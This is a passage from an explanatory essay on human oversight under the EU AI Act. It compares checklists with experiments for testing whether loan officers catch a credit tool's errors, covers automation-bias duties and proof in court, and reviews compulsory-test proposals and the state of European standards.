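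A checklist is quick, and an auditor can use it without training in psychology. But the developer in the invented test above could tick all these items for a page that left the bank with as many wrong decisions as before. Adding items wouldn't necessarily help, since the list has no natural end. Langer and colleagues mention reviewers' skills and maximum shift length as possible additions.

In an experiment, reviewers would oversee the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they detected wrong outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the system correctly. This would provide direct evidence, but it requires money and people trained in this kind of research. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, for instance whether to do so after every update or change of staff.

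Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods by running an experiment only where the checklist leaves doubt. That would save money, but a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, and then nobody would run the experiment. It might be better to choose the method based on the role that review plays. If the developer's risk assessment relies on loan officers to catch misread incomes, the developer should have to show that they do. If the tool would be safe enough without review, a checklist may be enough.

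They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, particularly if the company can explain to an auditor afterwards why its approach was the best possible. A developer could ease this concern by writing down, before the test, what result would make it change the instructions.

### Proving a breach of the duty on automation bias

Article 14 requires developers to enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that developers will just add a paragraph saying that the bias exists. They argue that a developer must check whether its measures work, because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system effectively. On a narrower reading, which they reject, the added paragraph would be enough, because the developer only has to enable awareness,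 and much of the bias comes from workload and training, which the deployer controls. Their argument is plausible, but the duty doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so a court won't be able to settle the point for some time.

Even on the stricter reading, a breach is hard to prove. A lawsuit usually concerns one decision or a few, and a single mistake is poor evidence of bias. If one officer misses 30% of errors and another misses 50%, the worse officer is only about 1.7 times as likely to miss any given error. Recreating the bank's review process in a later experiment would probably cost too much.

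A court may also be unable to say what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool that its developer treats as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the employer invites four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75% and the result fails the test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a reviewer might reasonably judge the selection fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such statistics. If people can't agree that the output was wrong, nobody can show that the reviewer was biased in accepting it.

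For now, Laux and Ruschemeier consider expert testimony the only workable form of proof. An expert could examine what reviewers learned about automation bias, or check their decision times for signs of inattention. Decision times can show that an officer approved 40 files in two minutes, but the spacecraft experiments suggest they are much weaker evidence that an officer who spent five minutes on a file checked it properly.

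The duty also covers only automation bias, not the opposite failure, in which reviewers override outputs without good reason. Laux and Ruschemeier note that it may encourage developers to make reviewers overcorrect, for example by displaying doubts about every output. This would harm the bank and its applicants. A developer that fears a fine for automation bias, but none for groundless overrides, has a reason to write the stern general warning that can make decisions worse. A regulator could remove this incentive by asking for the rates of both failures.

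A good test result wouldn't settle every legal question either. In its SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice treated a score as an automated decision under the GDPR if the lender's final decision depended decisively on it, even where an employee had real authority to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a bank can satisfy the AI Act's oversight rules and still fall under this ruling. This may be true of a bank whose officers rightly accept nearly every recommendation of a very accurate tool.

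### The proposal for compulsory tests

Walter proposed in 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft, that developers of high-risk systems should have to test human oversight as part of the conformity assessment before sale. In its simplest form, the test would compare outcomes under human oversight with those that would have occurred without it. Before the Act was adopted, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials. The final Act does not explicitly require either kind of test.

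For the loan tool, Walter's simplest test compares the errors left after review with the 50 in 1,000 that the tool makes on its own. This would have revealed the problem with the officer who spends 100 hours to prevent one error. But the test measures the whole arrangement, so it can't show whether the instructions, the workload or the screen is at fault. It also requires knowing the right decisions, which in lending means either waiting for defaults or using seeded errors.

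Deciding what should follow from a failed test is also difficult. Walter would limit or prohibit reliance on human oversight where it doesn't prevent harm. The opinion piece proposes keeping a system off the market in its current form if it shows biases that oversight can't prevent. These remedies suit different cases. Removing officers' review improves decisions if they make a very accurate tool's results worse, but it leaves discrimination in place if the tool discriminates and they can't correct it.

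The time a developer must ask of each customer depends heavily on the developer's size. Two groups that each spend 123 hours need about 250 hours of officers' time, or nearly 500 with a multiplier of 1.9, not counting the time to prepare files and analyse results. Shared among fifty banks, the larger figure is less than ten hours each. A small firm with two customers would have to ask each for almost 250 hours, and might have to ask again after an update. Langer and colleagues worry that even uncertainty about the rules could discourage small businesses from using AI.

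Laux and Ruschemeier say that testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose such a costly measure on every high-risk system. They suggest that standards should instead refer to the current state of research, perhaps with a checklist that psychologists have verified. That would be cheaper and could at least discourage methods that have repeatedly failed, but it couldn't show whether one page of instructions helps one bank's officers.

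### European standards and guidance

In practice, the choice between a checklist and an experiment may depend on technical standards. If a developer follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, regulators presume that the developer's system meets the AI Act requirements that the standard covers. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest.

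The European standard on human oversight has reached the draft stage. DIN published the German edition of the draft, prEN 18229-3, as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October. Its table of contents lists separate clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias, training material and instructions for use. It also covers measures the deployer carries out. The draft is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same document.

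A clause on testing is promising because it could give developers a reason to go beyond notification. However, awareness and testing together take up less than one page, leaving little room for a detailed method, and the wording may change before publication. The process is also under scrutiny. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced a request to the Commission for more openness in the standards bodies' work.

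The European Commission's guidance is incomplete. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) help companies work out whether a system is high-risk, but don't cover how to oversee it. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements as planned for 2026, but they don't seem to have appeared yet.

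Until the European standards are ready, developers can consult the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which gives practical interim recommendations from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. They can also consult ISO/IEC's international draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which was open for comment until February 2026. Neither document gives a developer the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. A developer that wants to sell its loan tool in December 2027 can't safely wait for the final wording, since recruiting banks, preparing files and running even one comparison could easily take most of a year.
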